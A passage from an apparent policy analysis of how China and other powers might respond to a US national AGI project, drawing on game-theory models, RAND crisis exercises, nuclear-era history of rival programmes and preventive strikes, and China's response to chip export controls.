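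The difference from the RAND model lies in the relation between the prize and the danger. Abraham and colleagues let A and c vary independently, so a big enough prize always produces a prisoner's dilemma. For Katzke and Futerman, a bigger military advantage also means a bigger danger. Suppose that the shared harm is always a fraction k of the gap between first and second place, so that c = k(A − B). The gap then cancels out of the condition, and accelerating alone pays only if

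0.5 − x > k

If x is 0.25, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma when the expected harm is less than a quarter of the gap and a trust dilemma when it is more, regardless of the size of the prize.

This argument is a good reply to people who want to race because superintelligence would be decisive. It is weaker against someone who thinks AGI would bring a large but limited advantage at a modest risk. Fearon's view that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI is compatible with that position, which could still produce a prisoner's dilemma. The third danger also matters less to some leaders than to others. China's leaders have no democracy to lose, and an American president might not mind having more power. Without this danger, the chance of success in the example rises from 39% to 56%.

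Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without much risk of war in only three situations: its adversaries do not understand what superintelligence means, it can keep the project secret, or its adversaries think they can still win. The third situation is a problem for supporters of centralization, because a lead long enough for a comfortable pause might also convince China that it had lost.

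Katzke and Futerman propose a verified agreement not to build superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and isolated from the rest of the economy, as weapons programmes were in the cases where verification worked. That was debatable in 2024 and looks doubtful now, because the companies with the most advanced models also sell AI to the public. A government project in its own buildings would fit the description better, but inspectors would still have to check that the companies were not doing the same work.

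Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This is true in a trust dilemma if the state trusts its rival, but false in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however much the two states trust each other.

### When shared danger does not restrain anyone

Root, Abraham and colleagues, and Katzke and Futerman all find that a large enough shared danger can make restraint worthwhile. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result by changing one assumption, that a country makes the catastrophe less likely by waiting.

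The paper compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose that a first strike costs I, succeeds with probability π and brings destruction D if it fails. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

With invented values of 10 for I and 0.5 for π, the prize must exceed 120 if D is 100, and 1,020 if D is 1,000. Countries have a stronger reason to wait when the war would be more destructive, because they survive if they wait.

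The paper's model of an AGI race assumes that the country that comes second gets almost nothing and that waiting has no effect on the chance of a global catastrophe. The second assumption would hold if the rival pressed on regardless. The destruction D is then the same whether a country acts or waits, so it does not affect the decision. A country that expected AGI to be ten times as dangerous would deploy it just as readily. Something similar happens in the RAND model, but only once the rival has accelerated, whereas this paper assumes it from the start.

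The assumption is too strong when there are only two serious projects. If the leader paused, the most dangerous systems would arrive later and the follower might feel less pressure. One country's restraint achieves much less when there are many developers. Centralization could therefore make each government's restraint more effective, provided that the excluded powers did not respond by starting new projects.

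| Model | Assumption that does most of the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, low shared harm | Being first is worth more than the harm that haste causes | Both accelerate |
| Abraham and colleagues, high shared harm | The harm outweighs the gain from accelerating alone | Both are careful if they trust each other |
| Root, first game | Sabotage pays whatever the rival does | Both sabotage |
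| Root, final game | Shared dangers accumulate | Cooperation can return |
| Katzke and Futerman | A decisive advantage brings equally grave dangers | Both hold back if they can verify |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Waiting does not make catastrophe less likely | Danger restrains nobody |

All of these models require estimates that nobody can make with confidence. Rendall and colleagues think it is very hard to predict how AGI and superintelligence will affect international relations, because uncertainty about the technology interacts with uncertainty about how societies will respond. Leaders will have to act on their beliefs about the payoffs, and exercises can provide some evidence about those beliefs.

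### American players face a Chinese AGI project

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. Rich Girven of RAND describes them as a way to bring structured feedback into a policy field that is still largely speculative. The scenarios range from a surprise in cyberspace to a robot insurgency. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president, and recommend what the US government should do.

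The Two Moonshots scenario puts the United States in the position China would be in if the United States started a national project. Predd and colleagues ran it six times. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. For comparison, Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that global AI investment would approach $200 billion by 2025. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

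The players' first problem was that they could not be sure that China's 12-month timetable was realistic or that the American company really had AGI. They wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad much better, to have a framework for working with the companies, and to be able to judge quickly whether getting AGI first gives a lasting advantage.

Many of the players' proposals would have sped up American AI. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. The players thus readily proposed a counterproject, or at least a faster version of what already existed, when they had learned only that China had made a decision and set aside money, and China had not yet built anything. If Chinese officials would reason the same way, an American announcement alone could set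 off a response.

Beyond that, the players disagreed, even though they had read the same intelligence reports, and mostly over the assumptions that distinguish the models. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese AI or accelerate American AI. Those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. In the terms of Abraham and colleagues, the first group thought that c was small compared with the prize, and the second thought it was large.

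A project's designers cannot assume that China has a single set of payoffs. China could accelerate its own work, obstruct the project or negotiate, depending on which officials take part in the decision. Evidence that the project takes safety seriously would strengthen officials who favor negotiating, while talk of winning would strengthen those who favor the other two responses.

Players who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended aggressive responses that would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. A government moving that fast might not notice that a rival had paused.

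### How far the exercises can be trusted

Two Moonshots is an imperfect analogy for China's position. In the second turn an American company says it already has AGI, so the United States is hardly behind. China would more likely face a rival that was ahead of it and had better access to chips. Someone who still expects to win has good reason to recommend speeding up, but someone who expects to lose may prefer sabotage or a deal.

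Six runs are also too few to show that a response is rare, even if it never came up. If 39% of all possible groups of players would choose a response, there is still about a 5% chance that none of six groups would (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The hundreds of other simulations do not solve this problem, because they include different scenarios.

League and Dawson (2026) describe further weaknesses of games with human players in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an article for War on the Rocks. Players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to measure, and their physical and mental state varies from day to day. Games also encourage action more than real life does. A player who has given up an afternoon for an exercise may find it unsatisfying to recommend waiting for more information, even though a cautious government might do that. Exercises may therefore exaggerate how quickly an excluded power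 would respond to a new project.

Designers can reduce these problems with simpler games, clear hypotheses and repeated runs with different players. But League and Dawson say that even a well-funded programme could not run enough human games to control for everything. They instead had AI systems take the roles of two nuclear-armed countries with a long and bitter border dispute. Using AI players makes it practical to repeat a game many times with one detail changed. However, the results show how the AI systems behave, and Xi Jinping's advisers might not behave the same way.

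Exercises in Europe, though they concerned the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, give a rare view from countries that might be outside an American project. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that governments in the crisis depended on whatever information the developer chose to share, and that international negotiations were too slow to help. The lessons included setting up multilateral arrangements that could start work quickly, and using public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information. An ally shut out of an AGI project might similarly make its funding or purchases conditional on access. That would be much less dangerous than sabotage, and could improve safety if it forced the project to tell outsiders about accidents.

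In August 2026 CNAS recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. This exercise would test the hostile responses more directly than Two Moonshots does. An exercise in which Chinese officials decided whether to stop an American project would be even more useful, but serving officials would be unlikely to play it candidly in front of Americans. They would have good reason to appear more determined than they were, to deter the project, or less concerned, to hide their plans.

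## The nuclear record: rival programmes, espionage and preventive strikes

Leaders in the early nuclear age made decisions similar to those in crisis exercises, but players in an exercise know that nobody will act on what they decide. The Soviet Union, Britain and China were each excluded from another country's bomb programme, and each built its own bomb. The United States seriously considered attacking China's programme but did not, while nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran have all been bombed.

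### The Soviet programme before and after Hiroshima

Soviet physicists were working on nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project began. By 1941 two of them had calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of nuclear explosive, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The German invasion that June stopped their work. In October a Soviet agent in London passed on a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible and might take two or three years. Moscow did not act on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap.

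Stalin approved an atomic research project in September 1942, but it stayed small. The Atomic Heritage Foundation puts the wartime effort at about twenty physicists and a few staff. In May 1945 the project's leaders were asking for another 400 people for the main laboratory. Soviet spies had by then reported that the Americans would test a bomb in July, but Stalin still didn't treat the matter as urgent.

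The Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) ordered a Special Committee under Beria to take charge of all work on atomic energy. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, reports that Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, to ask for whatever he liked. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the order.

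Stalin's government had known about Western bomb work for almost four years, but it launched a crash programme only after the bomb had worked. By contrast, the American players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise wanted to speed up as soon as they heard of China's plan. If Chinese leaders were as sceptical about AGI as Beria was about the bomb, an American project might make a lot of progress before they reacted strongly. But Chinese leaders know this history and may not want to repeat the Soviet mistake.

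The Americans also tried to keep uranium out of Soviet hands. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. American troops had removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to come under Soviet control. But Soviet scientists found another 100 tons hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in East Germany, and uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it. Advanced AI chips have to be manufactured, so denial may work better against an AI counterproject than it did against a nuclear one.

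*History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway, 2004) reviews a history by Arkadii Kruglov, who worked in that industry for many years. Kruglov writes that the rush for quick results damaged the environment and led managers to neglect workers' health and safety. The programme still missed Kurchatov's first target of 1947, and problems shut its first plutonium reactor for a year.

Holloway began his research sympathetic to the physicist Niels Bohr, who thought openness could lead to cooperation, but ended it unconvinced. He thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb however open the Americans had been, because the American monopoly worried him. Holloway still thinks President Truman should have told Stalin plainly about the bomb before using it. This might have made later relations less hostile, though he admits that Stalin could have taken it as a threat. The two governments had no substantive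 talks about the bomb until June 1946, when United Nations negotiations began on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control.

Telling Stalin about the bomb would not have given him any control over it, so the case is better evidence about reassurance than about sharing control. Reassurance alone probably would not have prevented a Soviet counterproject.

The American nuclear monopoly also made the Soviets harder to deal with on other subjects. They knew from their spies that the United States had very few bombs, nine in 1946 and 56 in 1948. Stalin didn't expect an attack, but he expected the Americans to use the bomb for diplomatic pressure, and his negotiators took a hard line on Germany and Eastern Europe to show that such pressure wouldn't work. Holloway thinks this helped destroy the wartime alliance. An excluded China might similarly become less cooperative in general,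 including in talks on AI safety.

### What the spies saved

The most useful Soviet spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who moved in 1944 to Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb. Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which worked by implosion: ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium until a chain reaction starts. He also warned them that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which can set off a bomb too early. The Soviets had no plutonium to study, so they couldn't have learned this themselves at that stage. Kurchatov and his chief designer were under pressure to work quickly and copied the American design.

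Estimates of the time saved vary:

| Source of the estimate | Time saved |
|---|---|
| A recent estimate in History Today's *Catching Fuchs* | 6 months to 2 years |
| The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1950, in Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* | 1 to 2 years |
| Carnegie Quarterly, which says the Soviets could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage | About 2 to 3 years |

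The first two estimates concern Fuchs alone, while the third covers all the intelligence. In each case, the time saved is short compared with the decades of rivalry that followed, but the American monopoly lasted only four years and might have lasted six or seven without espionage.

Stolen designs couldn't have saved the Soviets more time because they still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Stealing model weights is more like stealing a finished bomb, since a thief with enough chips could run the model at once without repeating the training. To build the next model, though, the thief would need computing power and skilled people, much as the Soviets needed uranium and physicists. Holloway stresses that the Soviets could use what they stole because their own physicists were so good. China's AI researchers would likewise be good enough to use stolen work.

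Fuchs was also a member of the British team. By including Britain in the Manhattan Project, the Americans had let in one of the best sources for the Soviet Union, the rival they most wanted to exclude. Every partner in an AGI consortium would add people who could spy for an excluded power.

### Two partners that lost their access

In 1941 Britain decided to build a bomb, but it then merged its work into the Manhattan Project. The US Congress ended the cooperation in August 1946 by passing the McMahon Act. According to Andrew Brown, the act allowed the death penalty for anyone who passed on restricted nuclear information, including civilian information.

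According to a British Academy chronology, two economic ministers argued in October 1946 that Britain could not afford the £30–40 million that a uranium enrichment plant would cost over five years. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, replied that Britain had to have a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and he won. On 8 January 1947 a secret committee of ministers, which never met again, authorised work on the weapon. Britain tested it in October 1952, according to a UK Government factsheet.

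The McMahon Act probably wasn't the only reason Britain built its own bomb. British officials had started planning for plutonium production in September 1945, and ministers approved a reactor that December. *What's the context?* (2022), a UK government history, notes that nobody challenged Winston Churchill when he told Parliament in November 1945 that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs. But exclusion took away the option of relying on a joint programme. Britain was a close ally and nearly bankrupt, yet it paid for its own bomb, so some of America's allies today might well start their own AGI projects if they had no say in the American one.

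China's case is similar. Mao Zedong authorised a full nuclear weapons effort in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. The Soviet Union helped and promised to deliver a sample bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how the agreement began to break down in June 1959. Neither the sample nor the key parts of a planned plutonium complex arrived. China carried on alone and tested a uranium bomb on 16 October 1964.

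| Country | Starting point | First test | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Crash programme, August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Britain | McMahon Act, August 1946 | October 1952 | 6 years 2 months |
| China | Soviet aid begins to fail, June 1959 | October 1964 | 5 years 4 months |

Exclusion delayed Britain and China by less than these figures, since both would have needed some time even with help. The three countries are also a biased sample, because all of them succeeded. Germany decided during the war not to pursue a bomb, and Australia later considered building one but did not.

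Britain and China had both learned about nuclear weapons from the partner that later shut them out. Khrushchev said in 1964 that the Soviets had given China the information and materials it needed for a test, though later reports suggested that this help was not enough. A government that joined an AGI consortium and then lost its place would have more expertise than one that was never a member, and it would also have a new grievance.

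### Why the United States left China's programme alone

President Kennedy dreaded a Chinese bomb. According to one of his officials, he wondered aloud about getting "kind of an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, listed ways to coerce China into signing a nuclear test ban, including sabotage, a blockade, an invasion by the Nationalist Chinese from Taiwan, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear strike. But General Curtis LeMay, then acting chairman, called overt force unrealistic because it could escalate and China might break any agreement it signed under pressure. He thought that whether the conflict escalated or China quickly gave in could depend on Soviet support.

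Kennedy looked for that support in July 1963, when his envoy raised the subject with Khrushchev. Khrushchev answered that having the bomb would make China more restrained. In September, Taiwan's security chief proposed commando raids on China's nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes carrying 300 to 500 men so far inland. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan to bomb the sites with conventional weapons, but it needed so many flights that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack instead.

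Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, was asking how much a Chinese bomb would matter. He concluded in October 1963 that it would not change the balance of power in Asia. American forces could reach China and Chinese forces couldn't reach America, so China's leaders would stay cautious. In April 1964 he finished a second study, on whether to attack. He found several problems:

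- The United States might not know where all the important sites were.
- An attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.
- Much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers recommended letting China's nuclear test go ahead rather than launching a unilateral, unprovoked attack, and he agreed. They left open an attack on the nuclear sites if war broke out for some other reason. They also approached the Soviets again about joint action, but the Soviet ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. Johnson was campaigning for election as the peace candidate and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam.

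Burr and Richelson think an attack on China's nuclear programme would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. China did not become the aggressor Kennedy had feared, and its bomb may even have helped to improve its relations with the United States later.

An attack might also have missed key facilities. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium and thought it had a reactor at Baotou, but the plant there processed uranium and China was building its reactor elsewhere. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou had produced weapons-grade uranium by January 1964, when Robert Johnson still thought the plant might be impossible to complete. On 15 October, the day before China tested its bomb, CIA scientists said that a test could come at any time but would probably come within six to eight months.

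The American government held back from a preventive strike on China's nuclear programme in 1964 largely because its analysts came to see a Chinese bomb as tolerable. A Chinese official arguing for restraint today would have to show that American superintelligence was tolerable too. That is harder, especially if the Americans keep saying that whoever gets it first will dominate the world. The argument from 1964 is easier to make if the project stops at AGI and China expects to have its own a year or two later.

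### Osirak and the dispute over its effects

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq for peaceful purposes and that international inspectors monitored. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. It is the best-known preventive strike on a nuclear programme, and scholars still disagree about whether it worked.

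*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, takes a favourable view of preventive strikes. It argues that the attacks on Osirak and, in 2007, on a Syrian reactor led to much longer delays than the physical damage alone would have caused, given what happened afterwards.

Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid on Osiraq substantially delayed Iraq, partly because the reactor was not well suited to producing plutonium for weapons. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, although it also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. The programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

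These accounts agree that the raid destroyed the reactor and that Iraq never got a bomb. They differ over what Iraq would have done without the raid, and over how much the raid contributed to what happened later. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites, and inspectors then dismantled much of what was left. Without that war, the Osirak raid might now look like a serious mistake.

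The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can push a weapons programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Fear of sabotage already encourages secrecy in an AGI project, and an attack could likewise increase it.

The Osirak raid did benefit the attacker in one way, by leading France to stop helping Iraq's nuclear programme. A strike on an AI project that depended on foreign chips might similarly frighten off suppliers, which would matter more for China or an American ally than for the United States.

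### Stuxnet and the bombing of Iran

Stuxnet, a computer worm that became public in 2010, was an attempt to slow Iran's nuclear programme without bombing it. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted it. The worm took over industrial controllers at the Natanz enrichment plant and changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, until some of them broke. The operators' screens showed normal readings, so for a while the engineers had reason to blame faulty equipment.

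Stuxnet succeeded in one respect, since Iran did not start a war over it. But, as Abecassis points out, it damaged only a small share of Iran's centrifuges, and Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Secrecy made Stuxnet safe to use but also limited the damage it could do, because engineers would have looked for the cause if too many centrifuges had failed.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran openly in June 2025. Israel started bombing on 13 June, and the United States joined in nine days later with attacks on Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment site deep underground. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that American aircraft dropped 14 of the largest "bunker buster" bombs. In a leaked early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. In July a Pentagon spokesman put the delay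 at one to two years.

The two estimates are far apart partly because nobody outside Iran could be sure what had survived. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that, when the attacks began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that it was unclear whether this material had still been at the sites, or whether Iran could recover it. Bombing also can't remove Iranian scientists' knowledge.

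The June attacks did not settle the conflict. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel struck Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei.

### Who gets attacked

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) was the first large statistical study of attacks on nuclear programmes. It covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons, and examines which circumstances made this more likely.

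In the version published in 2010, Fuhrmann and Kreps argue that states attack when a rival's bomb would seriously threaten them, and that the threat is greater when the rival has a history of violent conflict with them, a highly autocratic government, or clashing foreign policy interests. If violent conflict had no real connection with attacks, a link as strong as the one they found would appear by chance only about once in 200 times. Another team reran their data and code in 2020 and got the same number, which rules out a calculation error but doesn't test whether the cases were well chosen.

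Their most surprising finding is that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally deter attackers. States would accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. This is a problem for a project that relies on threats of retaliation to protect its data centres.

But the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, and both the United States and China have them. In Fuhrmann's longer list of cases, governments several times considered attacking a nuclear-armed state's programme, but only Iraq did so. The Soviet Union, for example, considered striking China's facilities during a border conflict in 1969 but did not. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War and missed.

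| Target | Country considering an attack | Did it attack? | Did the target have nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Yes | No |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Yes | No |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Yes | No |
| China, 1963–64 | United States | No | Not until October 1964 |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | No | Probably not |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | No | Yes |

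China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994 also suggest that the threat of conventional retaliation helps deter attacks. Fuhrmann says the United States attacked neither partly because the military consequences looked too severe. In the 1980s, India dropped plans to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant partly because its leaders expected international condemnation. Such factors can decide individual cases without showing up in the statistics, particularly when there are so few attacks to count.

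Attackers also preferred easy targets. Iraq and Syria had each kept most of the important parts of their nuclear programmes in one place. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) thought an attack on Iran unlikely because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have hidden some, and had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. In 2024 Iran and Israel openly fired on each other's territory, and the attack came the following year. The theory about conflict therefore holds up quite well, but poor prospects of success discouraged the attackers less than Fuhrmann and Kreps had expected.

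Fuhrmann adds that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, even though several democracies, including Britain, France and India, were also working on a bomb. This seems to suggest that a Chinese counterproject is in more danger than an American project, but it may only reflect who the attackers were, since Israel and the United States carried out most of the famous strikes. Knowing that a superintelligence belonged to a democracy would hardly reassure China's leaders.

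The history also bears on Burdette and Demelash's view that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet programme to keep it. It had few bombs and thought it had more time, since US intelligence in 1946 expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. An American government with AGI might have a better idea of how close China was to building its own, and more ways to stop it.

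### Iranian drones over Amazon's data centres

The first clear example of a military attack on a major cloud company came on 1 March 2026, the day after Khamenei's death, when Iran fired drones and missiles at several Gulf states. Two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck", in the company's words, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran confirmed targeting Amazon's infrastructure. Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline.

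*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes outages in banking and payments, and notes that the cloud consists of buildings at fixed locations. The attacks support Harris and Harris's claim about how cheaply an attacker could damage a data centre. They also show the risk of spreading an AI project among allies, as a consortium might. Iran could easily reach Amazon's buildings in the Gulf, but would have had great trouble hitting one in Virginia.

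But this was retaliation in the middle of a war, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop a particular AI project. Iran risked little by attacking because the United States and Israel were already bombing it. China would be deciding whether to start a war, so the attack is much better evidence of how vulnerable data centres are than of whether China would hit one.

### Speed, visibility and civilian use

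AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that change what this history implies, most clearly in how much a short delay matters. Allied bombers hit a heavy-water plant in Norway in November 1943 and set back the German programme by a few months. The low estimate of the delay to Iran's programme from the 2025 strikes is also a few months. Such a delay achieves little if the target needs years to build a bomb and its rival wants to stop it for good. In an AI race, where the leader may be only months ahead, the same delay could put the attacker in front. Attacks that were hardly worth making on a nuclear programme might therefore be tempting against an AGI project.

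Governments may also have less time to decide how to respond to a rival's AI project. Kennedy first raised the Chinese bomb with Khrushchev in June 1961, and President Johnson decided against an attack more than three years later. In between, the US government became less alarmed about the bomb. If it had been forced to decide in the summer of 1963, it would have done so without Robert Johnson's analysis of an attack. Chinese leaders who saw an American project automating its own research might have to decide within months, while they were still alarmed.

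Large AI data centres are much easier to find than China's nuclear plants were in 1963, but satellite images don't show what the data centres are training. American analysts photographed China for years and were still wrong about the type of bomb it was building. For now, though, private companies keep releasing their models to the public, so China gets regular evidence of what American AI can do. A secret national project would end that. China might then know too little about American progress until it got a shock like the one Stalin had in August 1945.

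Almost all large data centres also do civilian work, but civilian use has not protected nuclear sites. Israel bombed Osirak, which was officially a civilian reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr in the 1980s, despite an International Atomic Energy Agency resolution against such attacks. Still, an attack on a data centre that runs payments and hospital records would hurt many people who have nothing to do with AGI, and some governments would hesitate. If the United States moved its AGI work out of commercial data centres into a dedicated government site, a rival could attack the project with far less harm to civilians, which would make an attack easier to justify and so perhaps more likely.

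## How China and other powers have acted so far

In 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls to cut China off from advanced chips and the machines that make them. China has never had to respond to a foreign AGI project, so its response to these controls in the years since is the closest thing to a real test of how it would react to exclusion. The comparison is imperfect because the controls keep China from buying supplies, whereas an AGI project would deny it any say over the finished product, which could be much more frightening. Still, the response is useful evidence because Chinese ministries and companies have spent real money on it, which doesn't happen in a game model or crisis exercise.

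### The secret effort to build chipmaking machines

Manufacturers print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, for about $250 million each. In 2018 the United States started pressing the Netherlands to keep these machines out of China, and ASML has never sold one to a customer there.

China has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine despite export controls, Reuters reported in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). A team that included former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, where it fills almost a whole factory floor. By December 2025 the machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The optics were the main weakness, because the team couldn't get mirrors as good as those the German company Zeiss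 makes for ASML.

The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips. But the Chinese team already knows that the method works, and it can take parts from older ASML machines that it buys second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer.

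Ding Xuexiang, a close ally of Xi Jinping, runs the wider chip strategy. Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes that have thousands of engineers working on it. Some recruits to the EUV laboratory received identity cards in false names and recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them. A camera films each desk, and anyone who succeeds gets a bonus. Most of this comes from anonymous sources, though patent filings and government recruitment documents support parts of it. The Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters.

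This project competes with the Western chip industry rather than with an AGI project. If AGI arrives before 2028, the machines will come too late to affect who gets it first. They matter more to whether chip controls can preserve a long American lead into the 2030s.

### What the controls caused and what China already wanted

The dates show why it is hard to say how much of this the United States provoked.

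| Year | American action | Chinese action |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | | Publishes a national AI plan |
| 2018 | Begins pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales | |
| 2019 | Bars American companies from dealing with Huawei without a licence | Starts an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts from abroad |
| 2022 | Imposes sweeping controls on chip technology | |
| 2025 | | Completes the EUV prototype |

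On one reading, China would have done most of this anyway. Its 2017 plan treated greater international standing as the main benefit of AI, ahead of security and economic growth, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall*. Chinese interest in AGI also predates the 2022 controls. Hannas, Chang and colleagues were monitoring the country's paths to "general" AI in July 2022 (*China's Advanced AI Research*), before the main controls took effect that October. The EUV effort dates from about 2019, so the 2022 controls can't have started it.

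The other reading starts from the American actions of 2018 and 2019. Washington was already trying to keep China from buying ASML's best machines when China began recruiting the company's engineers. One of Reuters' sources said China wanted the United States "100% kicked out of its supply chains". China would have had less reason to spend so much on that if it could have relied on foreign suppliers. Yang Jianlei (2026) argues in *The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?*, published in the Communist Party journal Hongqi Wengao, that outside pressure often stimulates innovation and could free China from the Western habit of simply adding more computing power. A Party journal has obvious reasons to present a shortage as an opportunity, but Yang also admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips.

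The most plausible account is that China wanted its own chip industry all along and that American restrictions made building one more urgent. The restrictions also made it harder. Three people familiar with the Chinese effort told Reuters that they had slowed progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

The chip controls slowed China by depriving it of supplies. A merger of American AI companies, by contrast, could make China more determined without depriving it of any chips. The United States can withhold supplies with or without a national project.

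### Huawei's chips and the shortage of computing power

Huawei's AI chips come from older machines that use deep ultraviolet light and can't make circuits as fine as newer machines can. The American controls cover those older machines too and are meant to keep China at least a generation behind in chipmaking. According to Reuters, Huawei takes part in every stage of production, from designing chips and the equipment that makes them to building finished products. Employees on its chip teams often sleep at work and may not go home during the week.

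Better machines alone would not solve China's problem. Besides the shortage of high-end training chips, Yang lists an incomplete Chinese hardware and software ecosystem, foreign dominance of the main deep-learning frameworks (software for building and training models), and too few people in basic research.

China has plenty of electricity, which may matter more as AI grows. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, reports a common view in the industry that power has replaced chips as the main limit on adding computing capacity. That abundance would help a Chinese counterproject only once it had enough chips to use the power, and merging all of China's AI companies would still leave it short of chips.

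Chinese models are catching up anyway. Zhou notes that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, ranked fourth overall among 189 models in an independent evaluation. Zhou attributes the rise of Chinese companies to efficient, cheap models with openly published weights, but American officials explain it less favorably.

### Copying models through their answers

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can pass on many of the same skills at a fraction of the cost. It is not theft of the model in the usual sense, because the developer never gets the stronger model's weights. AI companies commonly distil their own models.

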